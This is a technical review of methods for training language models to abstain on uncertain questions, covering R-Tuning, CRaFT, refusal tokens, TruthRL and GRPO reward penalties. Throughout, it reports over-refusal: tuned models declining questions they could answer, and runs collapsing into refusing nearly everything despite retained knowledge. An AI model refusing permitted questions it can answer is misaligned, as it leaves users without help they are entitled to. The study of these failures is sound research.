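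Zhang and colleagues tested three early open models, the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. All three are far behind current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the main experiments, they trained the models on questions from half of the subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, or from half of the relations in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions on topics such as a person's citizenship. They kept the other halves for testing.

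The R-Tuning paper ranks answers by confidence and reports average precision, which is 100% when every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. With the largest model, R-Tuning scored 68.9% on familiar MMLU subjects, compared with 51.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. On familiar ParaRel relations the scores were nearly equal, at 94.4% and 94.0%. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so these gains don't by themselves show that the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

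The results for R-Tuning-R are easier to interpret because Zhang and colleagues also ran the untuned model on the questions that the tuned model answered. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | Answered | Accuracy on those answered | Untuned model on the same questions | Untuned model on the refused questions | Refused although the untuned model was right, share of all questions |
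|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar relations | 44.0% | 87.1% | 78.5% | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| ParaRel, new relations | 30.2% | 76.1% | 69.0% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 42.5% | 57.5% | 55.5% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48.3% | 67.3% | 62.5% | 33.6% | 17.4% |

The tuned model refused the harder questions. On ParaRel's familiar relations, it refused about a sixth of the questions that the untuned model had answered correctly. On MMLU it refused about two fifths of such questions, but this lost little knowledge, because the untuned model got only 31% of the refused questions right and random guessing among four options gets 25%.

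### The penalty hidden in the labels

Zhang and colleagues never state a penalty for wrong answers, but their labels imply one. The derivation below is not in their paper and uses only the training loss.

Suppose that a group of training questions looks the same to the model, so that nothing it computes separates the ones it got right from the ones it got wrong. It got a fraction q of them right, which means that a fraction q of the training texts end in "sure" and the rest in "unsure". If the model gives "sure" a probability p throughout the group, its average loss there is

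−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, it will therefore write "sure" whenever q is above one half. An answer threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an error penalty of λ = 1. A developer who thinks an error is nine times as bad as an abstention would want "unsure" for every group below 0.9, and the standard labels don't provide that.

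The table roughly fits this. In every row, the untuned model was right more than half the time on the answered questions and less than half the time on the refused ones. But these are averages over large groups, and they would look similar with a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6.

In R-Tuning-R, the choice of refusal phrases affects the threshold. Seven of the 16 phrases begin with "There is". If the training data uses all 16 equally often, the model's own guess gets a probability of about q, while "There" gets 7/16 × (1 − q) as a first word. The guess is more likely than "There" whenever q exceeds 7/23, or about 0.30. A single fixed refusal phrase would bring the threshold back to 0.5.

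Developers can move the threshold by repeating the "unsure" examples. If each one appears w times, the best probability for "sure" becomes q/(q + w(1 − q)), which exceeds one half when q > w/(1 + w). Here w takes the place of λ, so three copies of each "unsure" example give a threshold of 0.75. The proportion of refusals in a training set therefore acts as a cost setting, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

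Real training can fall well short of this ideal. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, used four refusals for every answer. Their 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model got about two thirds of MMLU questions right before tuning, so the natural mix would have been one refusal for every two answers. Using eight times as many refusals per answer should raise the threshold to nearly 0.9. Yet after tuning on labels based only on correctness, a quarter of the model's answers were still wrong. One likely reason is that the derivation assumes the model learns how often each label occurs among similar questions, whereas a model trained on 5,000 questions three times can memorize individual labels.

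### Labels from repeated sampling

Asking each question once gives a noisy label. A question that the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly may be labeled "sure" on one try and "unsure" on the next. Several methods therefore ask each question repeatedly and label it "known" only if the share of correct replies reaches a cut-off. Zhu and colleagues sample ten replies to each open-ended question.

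Changing the cut-off changes the abstention threshold. Suppose the model has the same chance q of being right on each attempt at any question in a group, and a question passes if at least eight of ten replies are correct. At q = 0.7, only 38% of the questions pass, so the trained model will abstain on the whole group, although single-reply labels would have taught it to answer. Half the questions pass at q ≈ 0.74, which is therefore the effective threshold and corresponds to λ ≈ 2.9. With many more samples per question, the threshold would approach the nominal 0.8, or λ = 4.

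This works only when uncertainty makes the model's replies disagree with each other. In another group, the model might always get the same 60% of the questions right and the other 40% wrong, with no internal sign of which are which. Every cut-off labels the same 60% as known, so the trained model answers the entire group, even at λ = 4, where it should abstain.

R-Tuning-U, another variant from Zhang and colleagues, doesn't need reference answers to find the uncertain questions. It samples ten replies to each question, measures how much they vary, and labels the most variable half of the questions "unsure". This fixes the proportion of refusals instead of the penalty for an error, so a model is trained to express uncertainty on half of the training questions whether it is right on 90% of them or 10%. In their tests, R-Tuning-U usually had higher average precision than plain R-Tuning, but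 for the largest model it did worse on MMLU.

### Why tuned models refuse questions they could answer

Zhu and colleagues trace needless refusals to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

Researchers use the term "static conflict" for cases where nearly identical questions have opposite training targets. They compared the model's internal representations of questions labeled "I don't know" with those of questions that kept their answers, and found many almost indistinguishable pairs. The model can't satisfy both labels, so it may refuse both questions.

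But opposite labels on similar questions also teach a model that it is right only part of the time. If it gets 40% of a group right, refusing the whole group is the correct decision at λ = 1, since this avoids the 60% it would get wrong, though it also loses the 40% it would get right. Static conflict does avoidable harm only if the model could have learned to distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

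The labels record what the model knew before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer, a problem called dynamic conflict. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on MMLU questions that it already answered confidently. Among the questions where the model had initially given the correct option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. By their counts, only 12% to 23% of such questions improved on TriviaQA. The MMLU figure includes any increase in probability, whereas a TriviaQA question counts as improved only if the model gives at least one more correct reply in ten.

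In the R-Tuning results, the untuned 13-billion-parameter model answered 41.5% of questions on familiar ParaRel relations correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66.5%, perhaps largely by teaching the model the expected form of answer. R-Tuning-R, which used the untuned model to label its training data, answered 38.3% of all questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to just 5.7%, compared with 33.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, the two tuned models score the same at λ ≈ 1, and ordinary fine-tuning scores higher when λ is smaller.

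To reduce both conflicts, Zhu and colleagues developed CRaFT. It first briefly fine-tunes the model on questions the model knows well, and keeps an initially unknown question only if the model's performance on it gets worse. It then ranks the remaining questions by how consistent the model's replies are. CRaFT keeps the answers to the known questions with the most consistent replies, assigns "I don't know" to the unknown questions with the least consistent replies, and drops the rest.

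The table compares it with labels based on correctness alone, for LLaMA-3. Each cell gives right answers, wrong answers and refusals as percentages of all questions, with refusals calculated as the remainder. The training questions came from MMLU and TriviaQA. ARC, a set of science exam questions, and Natural Questions, a set of questions from real web searches, were not used in training.

| Test | Untuned | Correctness labels | CRaFT |
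|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67, 33, 0 | 64, 22, 15 | 53, 10, 37 |
| ARC | 81, 20, 0 | 79, 16, 4 | 74, 13, 13 |
| TriviaQA | 67, 33, 0 | 45, 13, 41 | 44, 11, 46 |
| Natural Questions | 40, 60, 0 | 17, 26, 57 | 19, 28, 54 |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, but on MMLU it declined more than twice as many questions as the correctness labels did. Across the two models and four tests in the paper, it gave fewer right answers in seven of eight cases. It usually avoids more errors for each right answer it loses, but whether that is worthwhile depends on λ. On MMLU, when an error and a lost answer count equally, the two methods are nearly tied, with 43.7 points per 100 questions for CRaFT and 42.3 for the correctness labels. At λ = 2, CRaFT leads by 34 to 21.

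Zhu and colleagues report a much clearer advantage because of how they score answers. Their Truthful Helpfulness Score works out to the percentage of right answers minus λ times the percentage of wrong ones, where λ is the untuned model's ratio of right to wrong answers. For LLaMA-3, λ is about 2 on MMLU, 4.1 on ARC and 0.7 on Natural Questions. The penalty for an error is therefore smallest on the test where the untuned model makes the most errors, regardless of how much harm an error does.

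The training procedure matters as well as the labels. Wen and colleagues describe work in which updating all of a model's parameters made it refuse too much and forget general skills. Training a small set of added parameters instead (LoRA) reduced both problems. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models kept their ability to answer when they learned to refuse unknown questions first and harmful requests second, but that they answered substantially fewer questions correctly when the order was reversed.

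### Removing facts the model doesn't know

Ordinary fine-tuning data can teach a model to guess. When a training response contains a fact the model has never learned, the model learns to make plausible claims without the knowledge behind them. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) removes facts the model doesn't know from the fine-tuning data.

The Recall Rewrite method breaks each response into separate claims. A second language model writes five questions about each claim, and the untuned model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the response without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. In 3,468 conversations processed this way for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen 3, about 79% of the factual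 claims survived.

Asked for biographies of 500 people, the model refused 252 times, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning on the original conversations. The share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims halved, from 5,061 to 2,561. From these figures, the method removed about 7,000 unsupported claims and 2,500 supported ones, so it is worthwhile if an unsupported claim does more than about a third as much harm as a supported one does good. On a second test, covering 500 people, places and other subjects, it removed about 1,300 unsupported claims and 1,900 supported ones, so an unsupported claim would have to do about 1.5 times as much harm as a supported one does good.

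Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the refusals concerned subjects on which ordinary fine-tuning had produced false claims, though the model also refused to answer about some well-known subjects. They also warn that one of their metrics treats every refusal as fully supported, which inflates the scores of models that refuse often.

### Refusal tokens

A model that has learned when to write "I don't know" has a fixed threshold for doing so, and changing it normally means relabeling the data and training again. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) makes the threshold adjustable. During fine-tuning, every response begins with a special marker that labels it as a refusal or an answer. The trained model generates the marker first, so the probability it gives to the refusal marker is available before it writes any of the response. The developer chooses a threshold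 T and inserts the refusal marker whenever its probability exceeds T.

This restores the threshold that a selective classifier applies outside the model. If the refusal marker's probability equaled the chance that an answer would be wrong, the procedure would be Chow's rule with a rejection cost of T, and T = 0.1 would correspond to λ = 9. A threshold can also be applied to R-Tuning's "sure" and "unsure" probabilities, but only after the model has written its answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also mentions earlier methods that add a rejection token to the vocabulary and shift probability toward it when the model is uncertain.

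Jain and colleagues label each question by whether it belongs to a type that the model should refuse, such as incomplete questions, requests for a personal opinion, or harmful requests. The marker's probability in their experiments therefore doesn't estimate the chance of a factual error. A developer who wants that estimate would have to assign the markers using labels like those in R-Tuning.

"Refusal Tokens: A Simple Way to Calibrate Refusals in Large Language Models" describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 to begin each response with a marker that labels it as a refusal or an answer. The training data combined general conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which resemble the refused questions but deserve an answer. On a test with 1,000 questions to refuse and 379 to answer, adding the markers reduced mistaken refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%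 without adjusting a threshold. Making the model refuse whenever the refusal marker's probability exceeded 0.1 increased correct refusals but also raised mistaken ones to 22.8%.

Separate markers for five kinds of refusal allowed finer control. Lowering the threshold for just two kinds raised correct refusals by 5 percentage points for one and 8 for the other, while mistaken refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. The researchers chose these thresholds using the test questions, so a developer choosing them in advance would probably see a somewhat smaller benefit.

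Replies don't always match their markers. Of 323 replies that began with the marker for answering, 46 were refusals. The probabilities also need calibrating before a developer can derive T from a known cost, because by the most direct measure they differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average.

### Refusals that depend on the prompt

Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse under the conditions in its training data, which often differ from those in deployment. For example, many deployed systems search for documents and add them to the prompt. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how R-Tuning affects such systems. They used repeated sampling to identify the questions that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could answer without documents, then varied the documents in the prompt and counted how many of those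 questions it refused.

| Documents in the prompt | Untuned | R-Tuning | Trained with irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% |

Irrelevant documents made the untuned model refuse a third of the questions it could answer, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. The last column shows a method that puts irrelevant documents in the training prompts too, so the model learns to answer if it knows the fact and refuse if it doesn't, whatever the documents contain. With ten irrelevant documents, the combined share of right answers and justified refusals was 62% with this method, compared with 46% after R-Tuning and 29% without tuning.

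When one of the documents did contain the answer, the tuned model's combined share was 79%, below the untuned model's 86%, because the tuned model sometimes ignored the useful document and refused. A model trained only on prompts that contained a relevant document never refused.

Whether a model abstains can depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the question had no answer. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping such an instruction permanently in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation.

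The experiment used reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning. Mixing the two kinds of prompt may also have taught the model to treat the instruction as the signal to refuse. The training texts in R-Tuning-R contain no such instruction, and those models refused without one. Still, the experiment shows that developers should test refusals with the prompts users will send.

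### Tracing abstention to individual examples

Most fine-tuning data isn't designed to teach abstention, but some of it still makes a model more or less likely to abstain. In one conversation from such a dataset, a user asks whether two works of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the training response compares them at length. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed to find the examples that affect abstention most and change them.

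The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much giving one training example slightly more weight would change the model's behavior. They measured that behavior as the probability of suitable abstentions on 300 held-out questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They ranked all the training examples by estimated influence and picked the top and bottom 1,600, each 2.5% of the data. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight or replaced their responses with abstentions, and retrained the model from the start.

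Deleting and reweighting had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2. The third column is calculated from the other measures in the paper.

| Examples rewritten | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 11% | 70.1% |
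| Random | 50% | 15% | 69.5% |
| Those predicted to encourage abstention | 60% | 20% | 70.2% |
| Those predicted to discourage it | 63% | 24% | 70.0% |

A small, well-chosen subset of the data can therefore change how often a model abstains, while random examples have far less effect. Abstentions on answerable questions roughly doubled, though Luo and colleagues describe this over-refusal as minor, and the share of right decisions hardly changed. Training seems to have made the model more likely to abstain but no better at identifying when it should.

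### Transfer to new subjects

Nobody can write refusals for every subject users ask about, so the usefulness of this training depends on whether models apply it to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that isn't tied to any one task. But Wen and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues found that abstention tuning generalized poorly across subjects and models.

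R-Tuning still often beat ordinary fine-tuning on the halves of ParaRel and MMLU that the models hadn't trained on, which is evidence of transfer. The largest model's average precision on the new ParaRel relations was 77.3% with R-Tuning and 64.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the new MMLU subjects, it was 77.4% with R-Tuning and 67.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. But the 7-billion-parameter model did better with ordinary fine-tuning on the new ParaRel relations, scoring 78.1% compared with 74.6% for R-Tuning. After training on a mixture of five datasets, all three models did better on a sixth with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning, by between 1 and 5 percentage points.

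Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest model refused 96% to 98% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, such as ones about invented animals. The untuned model refused 5% to 28% of them, even though its prompt allowed it to refuse. These sets contain no answerable questions, so a model that refused every unfamiliar question would do just as well.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on refusals of only one kind of question, those about events after its training ended. Its refusal rate rose from about 40% to 50% on other kinds of question that it should decline, but also from about 0% to 15% on ordinary TriviaQA questions, which it should answer. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented both increases, including the useful one. Luo and colleagues similarly found that their rewritten examples mainly increased abstention on the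 kinds of question they targeted. On underspecified questions, those examples often increased abstention less than randomly chosen ones did.

Zhu and colleagues' results on transfer from TriviaQA to Natural Questions are the most discouraging, because both datasets ask for short facts and transfer should be easy. After training on TriviaQA with correctness labels, LLaMA-3 refused 57% of Natural Questions but got 60% of the rest wrong, the same error rate the untuned model had on the full set. CRaFT lowered the error rate only to 59%. Telling the untuned model that it could say "I don't know" lowered it to 55%, and the model answered far more questions. Transfer from MMLU to ARC was better. The error rate on answered questions fell from 19% to 17% with correctness labels and to 15% with CRaFT.

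The failure on Natural Questions may have come from worse answers rather than poor choices about when to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, without any added refusals, cut the model's right answers on Natural Questions from 40% to 21%. Running the untuned model on the questions that the tuned model chose to answer would test this explanation. Zhang and colleagues did this for ParaRel's new relations. The untuned model was right on 69% of the answered questions and 20% of the refused ones, so the decision about when to refuse had transferred well, at least between relations within one dataset.

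## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers

Fine-tuning on refusals sets the penalty for an error indirectly, through the labels and the share of refusals in the data. In reinforcement learning, a developer can write that penalty into the reward. The three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, so a model that maximizes it should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ). The model learns from its own current responses, so developers don't have to label in advance which questions it can answer correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) credits Godin and colleagues (2019) with an early version of this reward for question answering.

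### Why a reward for correctness alone removes abstention

Many of these experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and a grader gives each one a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

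Suppose a group contains two right answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions.

| Response | Correctness-only reward | Advantage | Three-way reward, λ = 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.44 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.12 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.16 |

A reward for correctness alone gives an abstention the same value as a wrong answer. If any of the eight responses in a group is right, abstaining therefore becomes less probable. If none is right, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. This reward can therefore lower the probability of abstaining but never raise it. When *KARL* trained two models this way on Natural Questions, abstentions fell to zero early in training and stayed there.

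The three-way reward treats the two differently. Abstaining becomes slightly more probable here because only 40% of the answers were right, below the 50% threshold, so the group's mean reward is negative. If four of the five answers had been right, the mean would have been positive and abstaining would have become less probable.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with λ = 1 to train two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A larger language model graded the answers. The table gives the results for Llama on CRAG test questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

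| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Correctness-only reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward halved the errors that remained after correctness-only training and lost fewer than 4 correct answers per 100 questions. It scores higher than correctness-only training at any λ above about 0.18. After training with documents, the model also answered more questions correctly than before, so it didn't reduce errors only by abstaining.

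The comparison with R-Tuning is less informative because the baseline was trained for a different penalty from the one used to score it. Wei and colleagues labeled a question "I don't know" only if none of 256 sampled responses was right. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, at least one of those samples would usually be right, and the question would keep its answer as the target. These labels imply a threshold far below the 50% that λ = 1 requires.

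They also tried other rewards for abstaining, keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the abstention reward is r, the threshold is (1 + r)/2, equivalent to λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). The last three columns of the table below are calculated from their figures.

| Abstention reward | Equivalent λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1/3 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
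| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but their main score penalizes wrong answers with λ = 1, the same penalty used in training with that reward. At λ = 3, the model trained with an abstention reward of 0.5 scores higher.

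The learned behavior carried over to a very different kind of question, the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The three-way reward cut wrong answers there from 16.3% to 12.7% and raised right answers from 83.0% to 84.6%, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of the problems.

### Training at several penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. In their larger experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and used 2,538 for validation.

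| λ in training | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% |

Each increase in the penalty produced a more cautious model. But when all five models are scored at the same penalty, the one trained at λ = 1 is the best for any penalty between about 0.2 and 5.7, including 1, 2 and 5. The model trained at λ = 2 is never the best. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed nearly half the errors and reduced right answers by less than 1 percentage point. Beyond that, the models lost many right answers for each error they avoided. Mohamadi and colleagues chose when to stop each run by its reward on the same validation problems, so the scores may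 be slightly too high.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth, and the separation was cleaner. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of λ = 10, over 99% of its answers were right, and it abstained on about a third of the puzzles, mostly the hard ones. During that run, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

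Models trained at different penalties can also work in sequence. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the λ = 10 model first and passed it to the next less cautious model whenever one abstained. On MATH, this cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, compared with 91.1% for sampling 16 answers from the λ = 0 model and taking the most common one. The cascade was wrong on 10.0% of problems because its last model almost never abstains. Leaving that model out gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, which is better than the λ = 1 model alone only for penalties below about 1.5. The cascade therefore mainly saves computation rather than improving the balance between errors and refusals.

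Jha and colleagues varied the abstention reward for two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward | Equivalent λ | Answer threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 45, 49, 7 | 65, 27, 7 |
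| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be due to chance, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is far too large for that. The Qwen results show why training should be judged by the right answers it loses as well as the errors it removes. At λ = 1, the Qwen model trained for that penalty made as many errors as the untrained one and gave about 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions, so on these figures training made it worse.

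Reinforcement learning also can't reward a response that the model never writes. On MATH problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training and 0% after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems but got only 35% right, down from 46% before any training.

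### How group normalization erases the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty the developer chose. Consider a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

The penalty λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and drops out.

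| | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Group mean | −0.125 | −1.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 2.976 |
| Advantage of the wrong answer | −2.65 | −2.65 |

If the single answer is right instead, its advantage is +2.65 by the same calculation. When answers are so rare that a group almost never contains more than one, the average push on answering is therefore

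2.65q − 2.65(1 − q) = 2.65(2q − 1),

which is positive whenever q exceeds one half. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derived this result for groups of any size. A developer who sets λ = 9 wants the model to answer only above 90% confidence. On a question that it has a 70% chance of getting right, answering loses 2 points on average, yet GRPO pushes the model to answer it more often.

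The penalty matters again when groups contain several answers. With one right answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions, the advantages at λ = 1 are +2, −2 and 0. At λ = 9 they are +0.66, −2.63 and +0.33, so the wrong answer outweighs the right one. For a question with q between one half and the intended threshold, training therefore lowers the answer rate when answers are common and raises it when they are rare. The rate settles at roughly one answer per group, so the frequency of these unwanted answers depends on group size, not on λ.

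Che and colleagues checked this by training a small component that chose between answering and abstaining, using a signal from a frozen language model. When it answered far less than once per group on average, the push was the same for every penalty they tried, from 1 to 9.

The problem doesn't arise at λ = 1, where the intended threshold is already one half. Below λ = 1, the effect reverses and the model becomes too cautious. Changing the abstention reward, as Jha and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that change in the same way. A simple fix is to leave out the division. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does this, which may be one reason their models responded to penalties well above 1.

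### Collapse into refusal

Che and colleagues' main result is that, under certain conditions, a model trained with the three-way reward drifts toward refusing every question, including ones it would almost certainly get right. This is a different failure, and it can occur even without the division.

The first condition is that answering every question loses points on average, which means the model's average chance of being right is below the answer threshold. The second is that the decision to answer depends on something shared across questions. The third is that the model samples abstention as an action during training. In the class of models analyzed, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

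Because a language model uses the same parameters for every question, training can teach it to decline questions it should answer. Suppose λ = 4.5, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 0.82. Suppose also that the model has a 25% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. If the model could adjust its answer rate separately for each question, it would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the hard ones. But a change to shared parameters can make "I don't know" more probable on both. Averaged over all questions, switching from always answering to always saying "I don't know" gains 2.5 points from the hard questions and loses only about 0.15 from the easy ones, so training favors such a change.

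Developers usually expect a second force to stop such a drift. Many reinforcement-learning setups subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs. Che and colleagues show that this pull fades at the same rate as the reward's push. Let p be the probability of answering a question, v its log-odds, v₀ the original model's log-odds and β the weight of the KL penalty. Answering scores s = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The two forces on v are

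reward: p(1 − p) · s

KL penalty: −p(1 − p) · β(v − v₀).

The push toward answering and the pull toward the original model both contain the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. For an easy question with s = 0.7, the push shrinks from about 0.18 to 0.0007. The pull also shrinks, even though v is by then far from v₀. Intuitively, the model can't learn that answering is rewarded if it almost never answers.

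The KL penalty also does little to discourage total refusal. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, refusing everything has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At a typical weight of 0.01, the penalty subtracts about 0.02 points per question, while answering everything in the example loses more than 2 points per question. A penalty that measured the divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero, but this isn't the usual choice.

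As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, which a developer watching the training curve could easily mistake for progress. Under the stated conditions, Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The model can eventually recover if its few remaining answers are mostly on easy questions, but this may take far longer than a normal training run. Recovery is slow under their assumption that the decision to answer depends on a signal with a limited range, which makes it hard to separate easy questions sharply from hard ones.

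### The experiment and its control

To test the theory on real models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with λ = 4.5. They built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points. The model had a 15% to 35% chance of being right on 80% of the questions and at least a 90% chance on the other 20%. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. Their training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out the normalization effect as the cause.

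They then tested the model on 500 held-out questions of the easy kind. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer the same questions, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge, and nearly all of its abstentions on them were needless.

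The control run repeated the training with the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping only their KL penalty. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of training, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of zero and a KL penalty gradient below 10⁻⁹. The size of the reward gradient in the control was 108.

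A single run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 collapsed just as quickly and then partly recovered. This model was already more cautious before training. When offered the chance to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer. Its median probability of answering had collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the mean was still only 0.65. In the matching control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

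These experiments cover one model family, short answers, and mixtures the researchers constructed to meet the conditions. Choosing between two fixed symbols is also simpler than responding in normal language, where a model can refuse in many ways or start an answer and then back out. Che and colleagues haven't tested refusals in free text.

### Why other training runs didn't collapse

Che and colleagues argue that this result is compatible with TruthRL's success, although the two seem to conflict. TruthRL uses λ = 1, so group normalization leaves its threshold unchanged. Its training data may also fail to meet the first condition, since retrieved documents make more questions answerable.

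As a rough check, the table uses other published results to compare each model's share of right answers before this training with the threshold it was trained for. The first condition roughly holds when the share is below the threshold.

| Model and questions | Right before training | Answer threshold | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, MedMCQA | 47% | 0.375 | 7% |
| Granite, MedMCQA | 47% | 0.5 | 78% |
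| Granite, MedMCQA | 47% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | 68% | 0.65 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 49% | 0.5 | 24% |
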